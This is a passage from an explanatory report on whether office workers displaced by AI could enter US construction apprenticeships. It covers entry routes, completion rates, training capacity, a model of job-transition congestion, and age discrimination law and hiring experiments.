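In Seattle, two special rules help experienced workers. If a non-union contractor signs an agreement with the union, the committee assesses its less experienced electrical workers and can place them at a suitable stage of the apprenticeship. It can do the same for workers who sign a union card during an organising campaign, provided at least 30 percent of their colleagues have signed, even if the employer never reaches an agreement. They take the aptitude test only for guidance and don't have to meet the usual education requirements.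 A newcomer can't count on an organising campaign, but two or three years of non-union work could also earn credit towards a union apprenticeship.

Helper jobs can lead to a union apprenticeship too. In western New York, helpers can join the union and work alongside a journeyman before they apply, according to BTPM (2026). The programme there expects applicants to have some practical experience and electrical schooling. Someone coming straight from an office would have neither, so they would probably start with a helper job before applying.

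Manufacturers that employ members of Local 134 in Chicago were short of workers, so in autumn 2024 the union invited unsuccessful apprenticeship applicants to a job fair with about 20 employers. Nearly 300 people came, and about 25 had found jobs by the time the union reported on the event. Making electrical equipment in a factory may strengthen a second apprenticeship application, but it is a different career from the one these people applied for.

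Pre-apprenticeships are short courses that prepare people for a trade, and some let them bypass the normal selection process. Pupils at Mount Vernon High School in Ohio who complete 49 online modules and 54 virtual-reality exercises in their final year can enter Local 1105's programme without a test or an interview. Eight pupils finished the course in its first two years, and the union accepted all who applied. Courses like this help schools and contractors, but they reserve places for teenagers before older applicants can compete for them.

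Adults have some similar options. New York City advertised four pre-apprenticeship providers with direct entry to unionised construction (Workforce1, 2021). They were open to city residents over 18 with a high school diploma, though one, Helmets to Hardhats, was for people with a military background. In Seattle, a recognised course can lead directly to an interview, but the applicant must still earn a place on the list.

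Most of these schemes are small, and some are not for professionals. New York's Pathways to Industrial and Construction Careers has placed more than 1,300 people since 2024, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani Celebrates More Than 1,300 Low-Income New Yorkers* (2026). The jobs are union jobs or pay the prevailing wage, the minimum rate that contractors must pay on many public projects. The scheme serves people on low incomes, so a recently laid-off manager may not qualify.

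Trades Futures, the building trades unions' network, trains about 7,500 people a year, according to America's Work Force Union Podcast's *NABTU's Dr. Tom Kriger on Trades Futures and the Apprenticeship Boom*. The podcast calls lack of information the biggest barrier to union apprenticeships, because parents know how to get into college but not how to get into the insulators' union. That may be true for the insulators, but it is hard to believe for the Chicago electricians, who have 20 applicants for every place, or for an elevator programme that fills its list in a day and a half.

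### Do family ties matter, and where are the women?

Knowing someone in the trade helps when applications open for only a few hours or days. Relatives can tell an applicant when to apply, which jobs count as experience and what the work is like, which helps in an interview. Some families have been in the same union for generations. *Apprenticeships offer students new career paths* (Belmont, 2026) describes Drew Hastings, a fourth-generation ironworker who was promoting the trade to high school pupils in Albany.

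One family is weak evidence of how often connections decide who gets in. The Seattle rules give no preference to relatives, and asking everyone the same questions leaves less room for favouritism than an informal chat would. Oregon's system leaves more room for it, because the employer picks from the top five. Washington's committee changed its process in 2026 and told applicants not to rely on advice from co-workers or current apprentices (Local 26 JATC (2026)). Applicants probably do usually ask them, but few people in an accounts department know an apprentice to ask.

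Women are even less likely to have such contacts at work. They hold about 4 percent of construction and extraction jobs but roughly 70 percent of office and administrative support jobs, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' household survey. Clerical workers also have the most to gain from trade pay. If AI removed a quarter of office support jobs, about 3 million women would lose their work, more than eight times the number of women now in construction and extraction.

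Many women may never consider a job in which they could be the only woman on site, and a five-year apprenticeship with early starts is difficult for anyone who looks after children. These are bigger obstacles than the formal rules. Seattle's programme bans discrimination on the basis of sex or pregnancy and must take active steps to offer equal opportunity, and San Francisco's encourages women to apply.

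Nontraditional Employment for Women, one of the four New York providers, addresses part of the problem by training women together and giving them a direct route into union programmes. A woman who has left an office job can meet others there who are making the same change, and she doesn't need a father or brother in the trade to tell her when applications open.

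## How many apprentices finish, and how fast can training expand?

American construction apprenticeships produce about 40,000 journeymen a year, and roughly half of the people who start one finish it. Programmes could train more people, but only if contractors have enough work for apprentices and enough journeymen to supervise them.

### How many construction apprentices are there?

Counts of construction apprentices for fiscal 2025 differ by more than 150,000. The Department of Labor's fact sheet *Construction* (2026) reports 480,399 apprentices "served", while Associated Builders and Contractors (ABC) estimates about 324,000 participants. Independent Electrical Contractors' *Merit Shop Apprenticeship Growth Accelerates, but Construction Workforce Gap Persists* estimates that 313,000 to 336,000 apprentices were active and 38,000 to 43,000 finished. Those ranges fit ABC's figures, but the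 two sets of figures aren't independent, because both associations start from the same federal data and add their own estimates for states that reported incomplete numbers.

Much of the gap probably comes from the word "served", which the fact sheet doesn't define. It most likely covers everyone enrolled at any time in the year, including those who finished or left. Adding ABC's 40,000 completers to its 324,000 participants gives 364,000. *Reaching the Goal of One Million Apprenticeships* (2026), a brief from JFF, a non-profit that works on job training, estimates that about 155,000 apprentices in all industries cancel each year, and that 46.8 percent of active apprentices are in construction occupations. If construction has the same share of cancellations, about 73,000 construction apprentices would leave each year, which brings the total to 437,000.

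The remaining 43,000 may come from different definitions of construction. In JFF's figures, about 329,000 of the 702,000 active apprentices have a construction occupation, but only about 274,000 work in the construction industry. ABC's 324,000 is the better guide to how many people are in training at one time.

The Department of Labor's growth figures are less reliable. The fact sheet reports a 28 percent increase over five years, but its chart shows construction apprenticeships rising from 308,000 in 2021 to 480,000 in 2025, or 56 percent. Most of that increase came in one year, when the number rose from 340,000 to 451,000. Apprenticeships in all industries grew by only about 6 percent that year, so a change in reporting is a more likely explanation than a boom in construction training.

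### How far would 40,000 journeymen a year go?

At the present rate, construction apprenticeships would produce 400,000 journeymen in ten years. Even if displaced office workers got every place, that would equal 3 percent of the 13 million displaced in the narrow count.

The 40,000 apprentices who finish equal about 7 percent of the 587,000 yearly openings in construction and extraction, so employers must fill most openings in other ways, for instance with labourers, returning tradespeople and workers who learn informally. A former office worker could also enter construction without an apprenticeship. But the licensed trades require documented experience, and the pay calculations that make a career change look worthwhile assume that the person eventually earns the journeyman rate.

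Expansion also takes years to produce journeymen. According to BusinessWest, a regional business magazine, ABC estimated that there were about 290,000 construction apprentices in fiscal 2024, so its count grew by 12 percent in a year. The number who completed their training barely changed, at about 40,000 in both years. Most of those who finished in 2025 had started around 2020 or 2021, so a programme that doubled its intake today would have few extra journeymen before 2030.

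### How many apprentices finish?

In *Factors associated with construction apprenticeship completion in the United States*, Srikanth, Baker and colleagues (2024) used the federal apprentice database to follow 335,212 people who started construction apprenticeships between January 2013 and June 2023. By the end of that period, 40.1 percent had cancelled, 24.8 percent had completed and 35.0 percent were still in training.

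The 24.8 percent figure understates how many apprentices will eventually finish, because many of those who were still training will complete their programmes. Someone who began a five-year programme in 2022, for example, could not have completed it by June 2023. The figure is easy to misread as a final completion rate, and the study's abstract presents it almost that way.

Grimes and Hoecker, of the non-profit Social Finance, avoid this problem in *Reaching One Million Active Apprentices Starts with Retention* by following everyone who started in the same year. Of about 167,000 people who began an apprenticeship in 2017, 46.8 percent had finished within six years, which is long enough to complete almost any programme. The figure covers all industries, not only construction, and the period includes the pandemic. They also warn that the database contains errors, because programmes enter the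 data by hand with few checks.

The Washington study's yearly figures give a rough estimate for construction alone. In the first year, 20.3 percent of apprentices cancelled. Among those who began each later year, 13.5 percent cancelled in the second, 9.8 percent in the third, 8.4 percent in the fourth and 5.5 percent in the fifth. At these rates, an apprentice would have a 54 percent chance of getting through five years without cancelling. That figure is slightly high, because some people had only just begun a programme year when the study ended and may have cancelled later. About one in two is a fair starting estimate for someone deciding whether to apply.

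The odds of cancelling an apprenticeship vary a great deal by trade. The last column of the table compares each trade's odds with those of electricians, adjusted for differences such as age, region and union status.

| Trade | Cancelled | Completed | Still training | Odds of cancelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elevator constructors | 20.3% | 37.9% | 41.7% | 0.52 |
| Electricians | 36.5% | 24.9% | 38.4% | 1.00 |
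| Plumbers | 33.5% | 27.1% | 39.3% | 1.07 |
| Sheet metal workers | 33.3% | 28.0% | 38.6% | 1.19 |
| Carpenters | 45.4% | 20.4% | 34.0% | 2.45 |
| Roofers | 58.5% | 11.3% | 30.0% | 3.80 |

Carpenters' median pay is only about $2,600 below electricians', but carpentry apprentices are much more likely than electrical apprentices to leave their programs. The study leaves out heating and cooling mechanics because they did not fit its list of construction trades.

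Non-union apprentices had 1.77 times the odds of cancelling compared with otherwise similar union apprentices. If 15 percent of union apprentices left in a given year, that ratio would mean about 24 percent of similar non-union apprentices left. The unadjusted gap is smaller, with 44.6 percent of non-union apprentices cancelling against 38.4 percent of union apprentices. This may be because union programmes train many labourers and carpenters, who often leave regardless of who trains them.

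Union training may be only part of the reason union apprentices finish more often. Popular union programmes pay more and have enough applicants to pick people who seem likely to stay. Someone who narrowly misses a union place and joins a non-union programme may still be more likely to finish than the average non-union apprentice.

Region matters about as much. The odds of cancelling were almost three times as high for apprentices in Texas and its neighbouring states as for those in New Jersey and Pennsylvania. Srikanth and colleagues suggest that state policies on wages, unions and family leave might explain the difference, but they did not test this. Black apprentices had 41 percent higher odds of cancelling than white apprentices, and the researchers cite earlier evidence of discrimination on building sites.

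### Are older apprentices and graduates more likely to leave?

Age makes little difference to whether apprentices cancel, at least up to 54. In the Washington study, 39.1 percent of apprentices under 25 had cancelled, compared with 40.9 percent of those aged 25 to 54 and 51.7 percent of those 55 and over. But more of the youngest group were still in training and could yet leave. After adjustment, apprentices aged 25 to 54 had 4 percent lower odds of cancelling than those under 25, and the oldest group had 7 percent higher odds.

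This is encouraging for late entrants, but the middle group combines 26-year-olds with people twice their age, so the result doesn't show how a 48-year-old would do. The oldest group is also small, at 2,364 people or 0.7 percent of the total, and anyone who starts a trade at 55 is probably unusually determined or already has related experience.

Women had 11 percent higher odds of cancelling an apprenticeship than men, but women aged 25 to 54 had 12 percent lower odds than younger women. This matters for the clerical workers who would gain most from trade pay, because many of them are well past 25.

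These records contain too little evidence on college graduates to tell yet whether a large group of former professionals would complete their training. Of the 335,212 apprentices, 2,084 had a bachelor's degree or more. Of those, 84 had completed, 370 had cancelled, and 78 percent were still in training, so most had probably started recently. College graduates' adjusted odds of leaving were about 7 percent lower than those of high school graduates, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

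### Why do apprentices leave, and what does it cost them?

The federal database doesn't record why apprentices leave. When Grimes and Hoecker asked unions, training boards and others who work with apprentices, the answers included childcare, transport, money problems and sudden life events. Grimes and Hoecker also suspect that many beginners find they dislike the work's physical strain, changing schedules and long commutes, which would explain why so many leave early. An office worker has less idea of what to expect than someone who grew up around building sites, which is a reason to try a helper job first.

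Australia has better information on why apprentices leave. The most common reason they give is dissatisfaction with their pay, conditions or workplace, according to INCLEAN's *Trade completion rates strengthen; non-trade results soften*. Many who leave still do well in the job market. Some American leavers probably do too, since a cancellation can mean that someone took a better job. But in most states, an apprentice electrician who leaves halfway through still can't work unsupervised.

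The earlier payback calculations assumed that the apprentice finishes. Suppose instead that a worker who could earn $45,000 elsewhere starts on half the median electrician's wage and has the yearly risks of leaving found in the Washington study. If everyone who cancels does so at the end of a year and then returns to work at $45,000, leavers would on average be about $16,000 worse off than if they had never started. For a 40-year-old who plans to retire at 62, the expected gain falls from $207,000 to about $104,000. The move is still worthwhile on average, but nearly half of those who try it would lose money.

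More apprentices could finish. In Australia, 58.7 percent of trade apprentices who started in 2019 completed their training, and the rate for electricians was 71.7 percent, according to NCVER's *Trade apprentices completing at higher rates* (2026). JFF recommends formal check-ins after 90 and 180 days, a mentor in the first year, and small payments for tools, transport or childcare. If such help raised the completion rate in American construction from 47 to 57 percent, the number of new journeymen would rise by about a fifth, to 48,500 a year.

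### What stops programmes from growing?

An apprenticeship is a job, so the number of places rises and falls with employers' workload. In New Zealand, where construction employs half of all apprentices, 24 percent fewer people started an apprenticeship in 2025 than in 2024, according to NEWS WIRE's *Apprentice numbers fall to a 15 year low* (2026). Numbers kept falling in early 2026 even though building work had begun to recover. A similar fall could happen in the United States if AI layoffs came mainly in a recession, as Briggs expects.

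Government incentives can increase the number of people starting apprenticeships. Trade apprenticeship starts in Australia rose by almost 18 percent, or about 2,400 people, in the quarter after a federal incentive programme began in July 2025, according to NCVER's *New apprenticeships data out now* (2026). One quarter's figures aren't enough to separate the effect of the incentive from that of rising demand for builders, but they show that employers can take on more beginners quickly.

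Sean McGarvey of North America's Building Trades Unions (NABTU) said the unions had the "infrastructure and capacity to more than triple apprenticeship enrollment", according to ENR, a construction magazine. He complained that the foreign investments announced by the Trump administration had not yet produced an hour of work for his members. McGarvey was lobbying for more building projects, so he had reason to overstate the unions' spare capacity. If he is even roughly right, a lack of classrooms is not the main obstacle to training more apprentices.

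Supervisors would probably run out long before instructors. If an instructor teaches 1,000 hours a year to classes of 20, and each apprentice needs 144 hours, one instructor can teach about 140 apprentices a year. A million extra apprentices would then need roughly 7,200 instructors, who would be hard to find because the best candidates are experienced tradespeople whom contractors also want. But at one apprentice per journeyman, those apprentices would need a million journeymen to supervise them. The five main trades have only 2.4 million workers, and some of those are apprentices themselves.

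Training all 13 million displaced workers over ten years would be impossible under any plausible ratio. If 1.3 million started each year and each trained for five years, up to 6.5 million would be in training at once. If one in ten wanted a trade, up to 650,000 would be. Adding them to today's apprentices would triple the total, which is about the expansion McGarvey says union training centres could handle. Contractors would still need enough work to employ them all.

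Registering a new programme also takes time. JFF says employers and others often call this a barrier, and that the Department of Labor promised in March 2026 to decide on applications within 30 days. Faster decisions should help firms that have work and want to train. Independent Electrical Contractors accuses state agencies of rejecting non-union programmes to protect unions, but gives no figure for rejections.

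In November 2026 the Department of Labor also removed affirmative action requirements from apprenticeship programmes. *Labor Cut $100 Million of Apprenticeship Red Tape* (Gayed, 2026), an investment newsletter article, reports that the department expects the rule to save $100 million a year. That is about $3,800 for each of 26,628 programmes. A first-year apprentice on half the median electrician's wage costs more than $31,000 a year in pay alone, so a contractor who has no work to offer is unlikely to hire one because there is less paperwork.

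JFF estimates that only 18 of every 100 people who take a pre-apprenticeship go on to a registered apprenticeship, though it calls the figure illustrative. The reason is often that no employer has committed to a place or the next intake is months away. If a city responded to office layoffs by opening many of these courses, most of the people who took them could still be looking for an employer afterward.

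### Can the United States reach a million apprentices?

President Trump set a goal of one million active apprentices in April 2025. The number rose from 396,000 in fiscal 2016 to 702,000 in fiscal 2025, but annual growth has slowed from 12.4 percent in 2017 to 5.4 percent. JFF projects about 843,000 to 850,000 apprentices by 2030 if growth keeps slowing. The building trades unions' programmes have grown more slowly than the system as a whole, while non-union construction programmes have recently grown by more than 17 percent a year.

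JFF thinks the country could reach a million apprentices by 2028 or 2029 if the government adopted its five recommendations, which include hiring 100,000 apprentices itself and requiring large federal contractors to train some. JFF advises on apprenticeship and has an interest in the system's growth, and it describes these projections as its own constructs. In 2023, the Minneapolis Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, thought much faster growth in construction apprenticeships was unlikely. Given ABC's 12 percent increase in fiscal 2025, the bank may have been too pessimistic, although part of ABC's count is an estimate.

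Even expanding to a million apprentices would absorb few of the workers displaced if AI eliminated a quarter of white-collar jobs. It would add about 298,000 places to the 2025 total, across all industries. If construction kept its 46.8 percent share, it would gain about 139,000 of them, enough for roughly one in a hundred displaced workers.

State plans to expand apprenticeships rely heavily on employers' money. Virginia Works (2026), the state's workforce agency, expects a $2.2 million federal grant to help raise the number of apprentices from 15,000 to about 18,400. That is about $650 for each additional apprentice, less than the median electrician earns in a week. The grant pays for recruiting employers and setting up programmes, while employers pay the wages.

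### Does any country train more adults?

Apprentices make up a larger share of the labour force in England than in the United States, mainly because England trains more people of all ages. Chalise's *Challenges and Strategies for Expanding Apprenticeships in the St. Louis Region* puts the share at 0.41 percent in the United States, compared with 2 to 3 percent in England, Germany and France. At 2 percent, the United States would have about 3.4 million apprentices.

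*Staying the course* (Huband-Thompson and Lillywhite, 2026) reports that people aged 25 or over made up 51.3 percent of new apprentices in England in 2024/25. The age mix is similar in American construction, where 55 percent of the apprentices in the Washington study were 25 or older. The small number of American places is therefore a bigger barrier to adults than any general preference for teenagers, though little can be inferred from either figure about people over 40.

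In the nine months to April 2026, 308,770 people started an apprenticeship in England (Salvador, 2026, *Apprenticeships offer employers a route to developing scarce skills*). The United States, with six times the population, has about as many starts in a full year. A levy on large employers helps pay for the training in England. But English apprenticeships cover office jobs and health care as well as the trades, and many are much shorter than an American electrician's. England is evidence that a country can run a large apprenticeship system open to adults, but not that it can train millions of them as electricians.

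The expansion for adults has also drawn criticism. In a report for the Sutton Trust, a charity that promotes social mobility, Huband-Thompson and Lillywhite object that starts among 16- to 24-year-olds have fallen by 35 percent since the levy began in 2017. A rapid American expansion for displaced office workers could draw the same objection, particularly if firms were also hiring fewer young people for office jobs.

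### What if displaced workers arrive faster than the system can train them?

The speed of job losses can matter as much as their number. Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too fast to adjust*, an economist at Torcuato Di Tella University in Buenos Aires and the Inter-American Development Bank, models what happens when many people need help with changing jobs at once. His formula for the number who successfully move into new work each year is:

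M = Z(1 − exp(−ρU/Z))

U is the queue of displaced workers who are still retraining or looking for work. Z is the most people the system can move into new jobs in a year, and ρ is the rate at which people would move into new jobs if there were no congestion. When the queue is short, nearly everyone moves at the rate ρ. As the queue grows, the number of people who get new jobs each year approaches Z, and each person's chance of getting one in a given period falls.

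In Levy Yeyati's main case, Z is 2.63 percent of the workforce a year and ρ is 1.26 a year, equivalent to an average wait of about nine and a half months. The table shows the wait for different queue lengths, assuming each length stays constant.

| Queue (share of workforce) | Completions a year (share of workforce) | Yearly rate per person | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | Almost none | 1.26 | 9.5 months |
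| 1% | 1.00% | 1.00 | 12 months |
| 2.5% | 1.84% | 0.73 | 16 months |
| 5% | 2.39% | 0.48 | 25 months |
| 10% | 2.61% | 0.26 | 46 months |

When the queue doubles from 5 to 10 percent of the workforce, completions rise by less than a tenth, so the wait almost doubles.

In the model, some displaced workers leave the queue because an alternative, such as disability benefits or early retirement, is worth more to them than staying. A longer wait makes staying less attractive, as do lower wages in the jobs they are training for. Those wages fall when many people qualify at about the same time.

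Levy Yeyati compares two transitions that end with the same amount of automation. AI takes 14.6 years to go from 10 to 90 percent of its eventual use in the slow transition and 4.4 years in the fast one. The share of displaced workers who permanently leave the labour force is 8 percent in the slow transition and 26 percent in the fast one. With half the capacity, those shares are 24 and 45 percent.

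The 8 percent comes from a January 2024 government survey of displaced workers, and the rate rises steeply with age. It was 3.95 percent for people aged 20 to 34, 6.41 percent for those aged 35 to 54 and 18.34 percent for those aged 55 to 67. The survey covers a single point in time, so some of them may have returned to work later, and some of the oldest would have retired anyway. The model uses an average worker and does not forecast exit rates by age in the fast transition. If older workers remained more likely to leave, their rate would be well above 26 percent.

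Congestion also means one person's layoff harms others. At the peak of the slow transition, each additional displaced worker costs the other people in the queue a total of 1.29 years of average earnings, slightly more than the 1.22 years lost through that worker's own transition. Employers have no reason to consider this loss to others when deciding when to automate. Doubling capacity would cut the loss to others to 0.31 years.

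A fast transition also brings the benefits of AI sooner. Levy Yeyati calculates that a fast transition would be worth the extra cost if AI eventually raised labour productivity by at least a further 12 percent, or 7.2 percent if time outside work has a value of its own. The higher of his two OECD-based scenarios is a 9.4 percent gain, which is enough only if time outside work is valued.

These results depend heavily on the rate ρ, which is based on people in federally funded courses, usually short ones, and on how many of them had a job two quarters after leaving. An apprenticeship takes four or five years. If ρ were 0.2, equivalent to five years of training, a queue of 5 percent would mean that only 0.83 percent of the workforce completed training each year, instead of 2.39 percent. But the model counts time in the queue as lost earnings, while apprentices earn a wage and do useful work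 as they train, so for a trade the queue is perhaps better understood as the wait for a place.

Capacity is even more uncertain, because Levy Yeyati assumes it. He sets capacity, Z, equal to the number of people displaced in the worst year of the slow transition, and says nobody has measured the real figure. His value of 2.63 percent would be about 4.1 million people a year across all routes back to work, if applied to the 155.5 million jobs in the official survey. The 40,000 people who complete construction apprenticeships equal about 1 percent of that.

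The model also displaces 31.5 percent of the workforce, while losing a quarter of white-collar jobs would eliminate 13 million, or about 8 percent of the jobs in the survey. If those 13 million workers lost their jobs evenly over five years and the assumed capacity existed, the average wait under the formula would be about 15 months, not counting those who give up. That is much less alarming than the fast transition, but it assumes that health care, other office work and the rest of the economy would take nearly everyone.

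Adding capacity in advance would help, but only a little if it grew slowly. If capacity grew by 5 percent a year, the productivity gain needed to justify the fast transition would fall only from 7.2 to 6.5 percent. Capacity could shrink in a slump. If Z fell by 24 percent, as apprenticeship starts did in New Zealand, the wait with a queue of 5 percent of the workforce would rise from 25 months to 31.

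## Do employers and training programmes discriminate by age?

Some employers and training programmes almost certainly discriminate by age, but there is too little evidence about construction to say how many. American law has banned most age limits on apprenticeships since 1996, and more than half of new construction apprentices are 25 or older. In experiments, employers filling office and shop jobs are less likely to call back older applicants, especially older women. Employers who pay for training also have a financial reason to prefer younger people, but it counts much less against a 40-year-old than against a 52-year-old.

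### How old are apprentices?

Roughly 40 percent of registered apprentices are between 16 and 24, according to JFF, so about 60 percent are older. Those are current ages, so a 26-year-old who started at 22 counts as older. In the Washington study, about 45 percent of people who started construction apprenticeships between 2013 and 2023 were under 25, and 0.7 percent were 55 or over.

The share over 40 is uncertain because the study puts everyone from 25 to 54 in one group. If the number of starters fell in a straight line from age 25 to zero at 55, a quarter of that group would be 40 or older. People 40 or older would then make up about 14 percent of new construction apprentices, or 4,600 of the study's roughly 32,000 starters a year. The true share is probably lower, since the number of starters is likely to fall fastest among people in their late twenties.

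Apprentices seem to be getting younger. Yoder reported that the number aged 24 and under rose 20 percent between 2022 and 2024, while JFF's growth rates imply a rise of about 12 percent for all ages. If that group makes up 40 percent of apprentices now, it made up about 37 percent two years earlier. The number of older apprentices still grew by 7 or 8 percent.

These figures can't show whether programmes discriminate, because they also depend on who applies, and few people of 55 want to spend five years on apprentice pay. Acceptance rates by age would be much better evidence, but the union programmes in Chicago, Long Island and Portland gave only totals for applications and places.

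### When did age limits become illegal?

The Age Discrimination in Employment Act of 1967 protects workers and job applicants aged 40 and over, but federal officials did not apply it to apprenticeships for almost three decades. The Labor Department, which first enforced the Act, excluded apprenticeships in 1969 because programmes had traditionally taken only young people, as an extension of their education. The department had already described apprentices as young people in 1963, when it proposed its first equality rule for "the programs by which young people acquire the skills" they need, according to its *Prohibiting Illegal Discrimination in Registered Apprenticeship Programs* (2025).

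The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which took over enforcement in the late 1970s, could not agree for years on whether to end the exclusion. Its members split 2–2 on a proposal to do so, according to the Federal Register (1996). In 1983 a federal court in New York found the exclusion invalid in *Quinn v. New York State Electric and Gas*, but the EEOC was not a party to the case and did not have to change its policy. In 1984 the members voted 4–0 for a new rule but never published it, and in 1987 they voted 3–1 to keep the exclusion. A rule ending the exclusion took effect in May 1996, after a lawsuit against the agency.

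The EEOC noted that employers had laid off many older people, who then had particular trouble finding work, and that apprenticeships could give them new skills. Opponents of the change did not deny that it would help these people, but argued that government training schemes already served them and that young people needed the places more.

Supporters also pointed out that women tend to enter the trades later than men, often after starting in a traditionally female occupation. An age limit therefore shuts out many women who did not consider a trade at 18. This still matters for clerical workers, most of whom are women.

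The 1996 rule covers all apprenticeships, including those that unions and contractors run together. A federal appeals court upheld it in 2005, in a case the EEOC brought against the Seafarers International Union over an age limit on training for merchant sailors. The rule was still in force in early 2026, according to CustomsMobile's *Apprenticeship programs*.

The judges in that case deferred to the EEOC because the Act doesn't mention apprenticeships. The Supreme Court ended this kind of deference in 2024, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, but left earlier decisions in place. A court in another part of the country might now decide the question without deferring to the EEOC. The EEOC would still have a good argument, since the Act plainly covers employers and unions, which sponsor nearly all apprenticeships.

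### What can a programme still do?

According to the Labor Department's fact sheet *Age Discrimination*, apprenticeship sponsors may set an age limit only if age is a genuine requirement of the job or the EEOC grants an exemption in the public interest. The fact sheet adds that the ban on age discrimination covers pay, job assignments, training and layoffs as well as hiring. A committee that admitted a 50-year-old but always sent younger apprentices to the best jobs could therefore be breaking the law.

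The Act does not protect people under 40, so a programme could turn down a 38-year-old for being too old without breaking federal law, though some state laws protect younger adults. The Act also allows employers to prefer an older applicant to a younger one, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *General Dynamics Land Systems v. Cline* (2004).

The Age Discrimination in Employment Act applies only to employers with at least 20 workers, and most American construction firms are smaller than that. This leaves many late entrants without federal protection, because people usually get into a non-union apprenticeship by persuading a contractor to hire them as beginners. Many states have laws that cover smaller firms, so an applicant's rights can depend on the state.

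The Department of Labor's *Apprenticeship Programs Equal Employment Opportunity* (2016) added a second protection by barring registered programmes from discriminating by age against people aged 40 or over. The department has now rewritten these rules. It called the old requirements "onerous and legally questionable", according to Colvin's *DOL final rule revamps antidiscrimination requirements for apprenticeships* (2026). The new rules take effect on 5 January 2027, according to GAO's *Department of Labor*, a review for Congress.

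Gayed reports that the new rule still requires programmes to obey age discrimination laws. The rule removes affirmative action requirements that included recruitment goals for race, sex and disability but not age, so late entrants lose no targets. They do lose some help with complaints, because the agencies that register apprenticeships will stop investigating discrimination and will refer people to the EEOC, the Attorney General or a state agency. The registration agencies can penalise a programme only if it has lost a case, has no appeal left and then fails to carry out the remedy.

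Representative Bobby Scott, the senior Democrat on the House committee that oversees labour policy, objected that the proposal would "greatly reduce civil rights protections for apprentices" (Scott (2025)). The department had argued in its proposal that the old rules duplicated other laws and discouraged employers from starting programmes. The two laws do overlap on age, so how much protection is left depends largely on the EEOC.

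### How hard is it to win a case?

A rejected applicant has to show that age decided the outcome. The Supreme Court held in *Gross v. FBL Financial Services* (2009) that it isn't enough for age to be one motive among several. Proving that age was decisive is hard when most applicants are rejected anyway. In Portland's 2023 elevator intake, about 160 people qualified for the list and never got a job, and the programme could tell almost any of them that others ranked higher. An applicant would need more evidence than the rejection itself, such as an interviewer's remark about retirement or figures showing that older candidates consistently got lower interview scores.

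The claim can also be small. The Act mainly provides for lost pay, which a court can double if the employer broke the law deliberately, and it doesn't cover distress. Suppose a programme wrongly rejects someone who then takes a $45,000 office job. If the apprenticeship started at half the median electrician's wage, the office job would pay more in each of the first three years, so the person would have lost no pay in that time. A court could award future pay or order the programme to admit the person, but a lawyer who is paid a share of the award has little reason to take the case. At Detroit's union rates, the same applicant would lose about $107,000 over five years and have a claim worth pursuing.

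Some selection methods disadvantage older people without mentioning age, which lawyers call disparate impact. For example, the Ohio electricians' local admits pupils from a high school course without a test or an interview. Since *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005), workers have been able to challenge such practices under the Act, but an employer can defend them by showing a reasonable basis other than age.

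Applicants may not be able to bring these claims. Federal appeals courts covering six states, including Illinois, Florida and Georgia, have ruled that this part of the Act protects only people who already work for the employer. In *Kleber v. CareFusion* (2019), a 58-year-old lawyer lost a challenge to an advertisement for someone with no more than seven years' experience.

The EEOC has also largely stopped helping workers with disparate impact claims. In an internal memo, the agency told staff to close nearly all pending complaints based only on unintentional discrimination, and to do so by the end of September 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *EEOC to Close Workers’ Disparate Impact Job Bias Charges* (2025). Paretti thinks it reasonably certain that the agency won't file such lawsuits itself (*EEOC to Close Investigations of Disparate Impact Discrimination*). Workers can still sue at their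 own expense, and one has sued the EEOC over the closures, according to the National Law Review.

This change is likely to matter most in hiring. According to the law firm Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), much of the EEOC's enforcement used to focus on hiring practices that could discriminate by age, and disparate impact let the agency bring large cases about screening tests and company-wide recruitment. Seyfarth expects the agency to retreat from this work in 2026.

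The EEOC files few age discrimination lawsuits. It brought 12 in fiscal 2023, six in 2024 and nine in 2025, but only one in the first half of fiscal 2026, according to the legal news site Mondaq. In fiscal 2025 it received 88,201 new complaints about all types of discrimination. It recovered $2.05 million through age lawsuits, less than 8 percent of the $27 million it won through all litigation, according to Brightmine, which publishes information for personnel departments.

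Lawsuits are only a small part of the EEOC's work. The agency obtained $660 million for victims of all types of discrimination that year, including $528 million before any case reached court (EEOC, 2026). Filing a complaint is free and may lead to a settlement, but a programme that quietly gives older applicants lower scores runs little risk of a federal lawsuit.

### What do hiring experiments show?

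Researchers can test for discrimination by sending employers fictitious applications that differ mainly in the applicant's age. *Is It Harder for Older Workers to Find Jobs?* (2019) is the largest American experiment on age. The economists David Neumark, Ian Burn and Patrick Button sent more than 40,000 applications for over 13,000 jobs in 12 cities. The high school graduation year on each CV implied that the applicant was about 30, 50 or 65. The fictitious women applied for administrative and retail sales jobs, and the men for retail sales, security and cleaning jobs.

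The gap between age groups was largest in administrative jobs, where employers called back 14.4 percent of women aged about 30, 10.3 percent of those about 50 and 7.6 percent of those about 65. In retail sales, the callback rate fell from 28.7 percent for the youngest women to 18.4 percent for the oldest, and from 20.9 percent for the youngest men to 14.7 percent for the oldest. The evidence of age discrimination was weaker for men applying for cleaning and security jobs.

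Neumark and his co-authors also addressed a weakness in earlier experiments, which usually gave older and younger applicants the same amount of experience. An employer might reject a 65-year-old with a ten-year career because of the apparent gap in their work history rather than their age. Neumark and his co-authors gave some older applicants a full career and others a short one, and still found strong evidence of discrimination against older women.

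Two other experiments had similar results. Joanna Lahey reported in *Age, Women, and Hiring* (2008) that younger women applying for entry-level jobs in Massachusetts and Florida were over 40 percent more likely to get an interview than women of 50 and above. In Sweden, Magnus Carlsson and Stefan Eriksson sent more than 6,000 applications for *Age Discrimination in Hiring Decisions* (2019) and found that callbacks were already falling for people in their early forties. Employers they surveyed doubted that older workers were as flexible, as ambitious or as good at learning new tasks as younger ones.

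None of these experiments covers a construction trade or an apprenticeship. Doubts about older people's ability to learn would presumably matter more in an apprenticeship, where the job is mostly learning. But the weaker results for men in cleaning and security suggest that the gaps in office work may not carry over to male-dominated manual jobs. Women in their forties might face both age and sex discrimination on a building site, but the experiments can't show how the two would combine there.

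The application process also affects how easily older applicants can be screened out. A non-union contractor who reads CVs can ignore them, much as employers did in the experiments. A union committee like Seattle's interviews everyone who passes the aptitude test, so it can't reject people by graduation year before meeting them. Age can still affect the interview scores, though.

The clearest lesson from the experiments is that a displaced 50-year-old secretary may take longer than she expects to find another administrative job. If her realistic alternative is a lower-paid job or months without work, a trade pays off sooner, provided someone will train her.

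### Is it prejudice or calculation?

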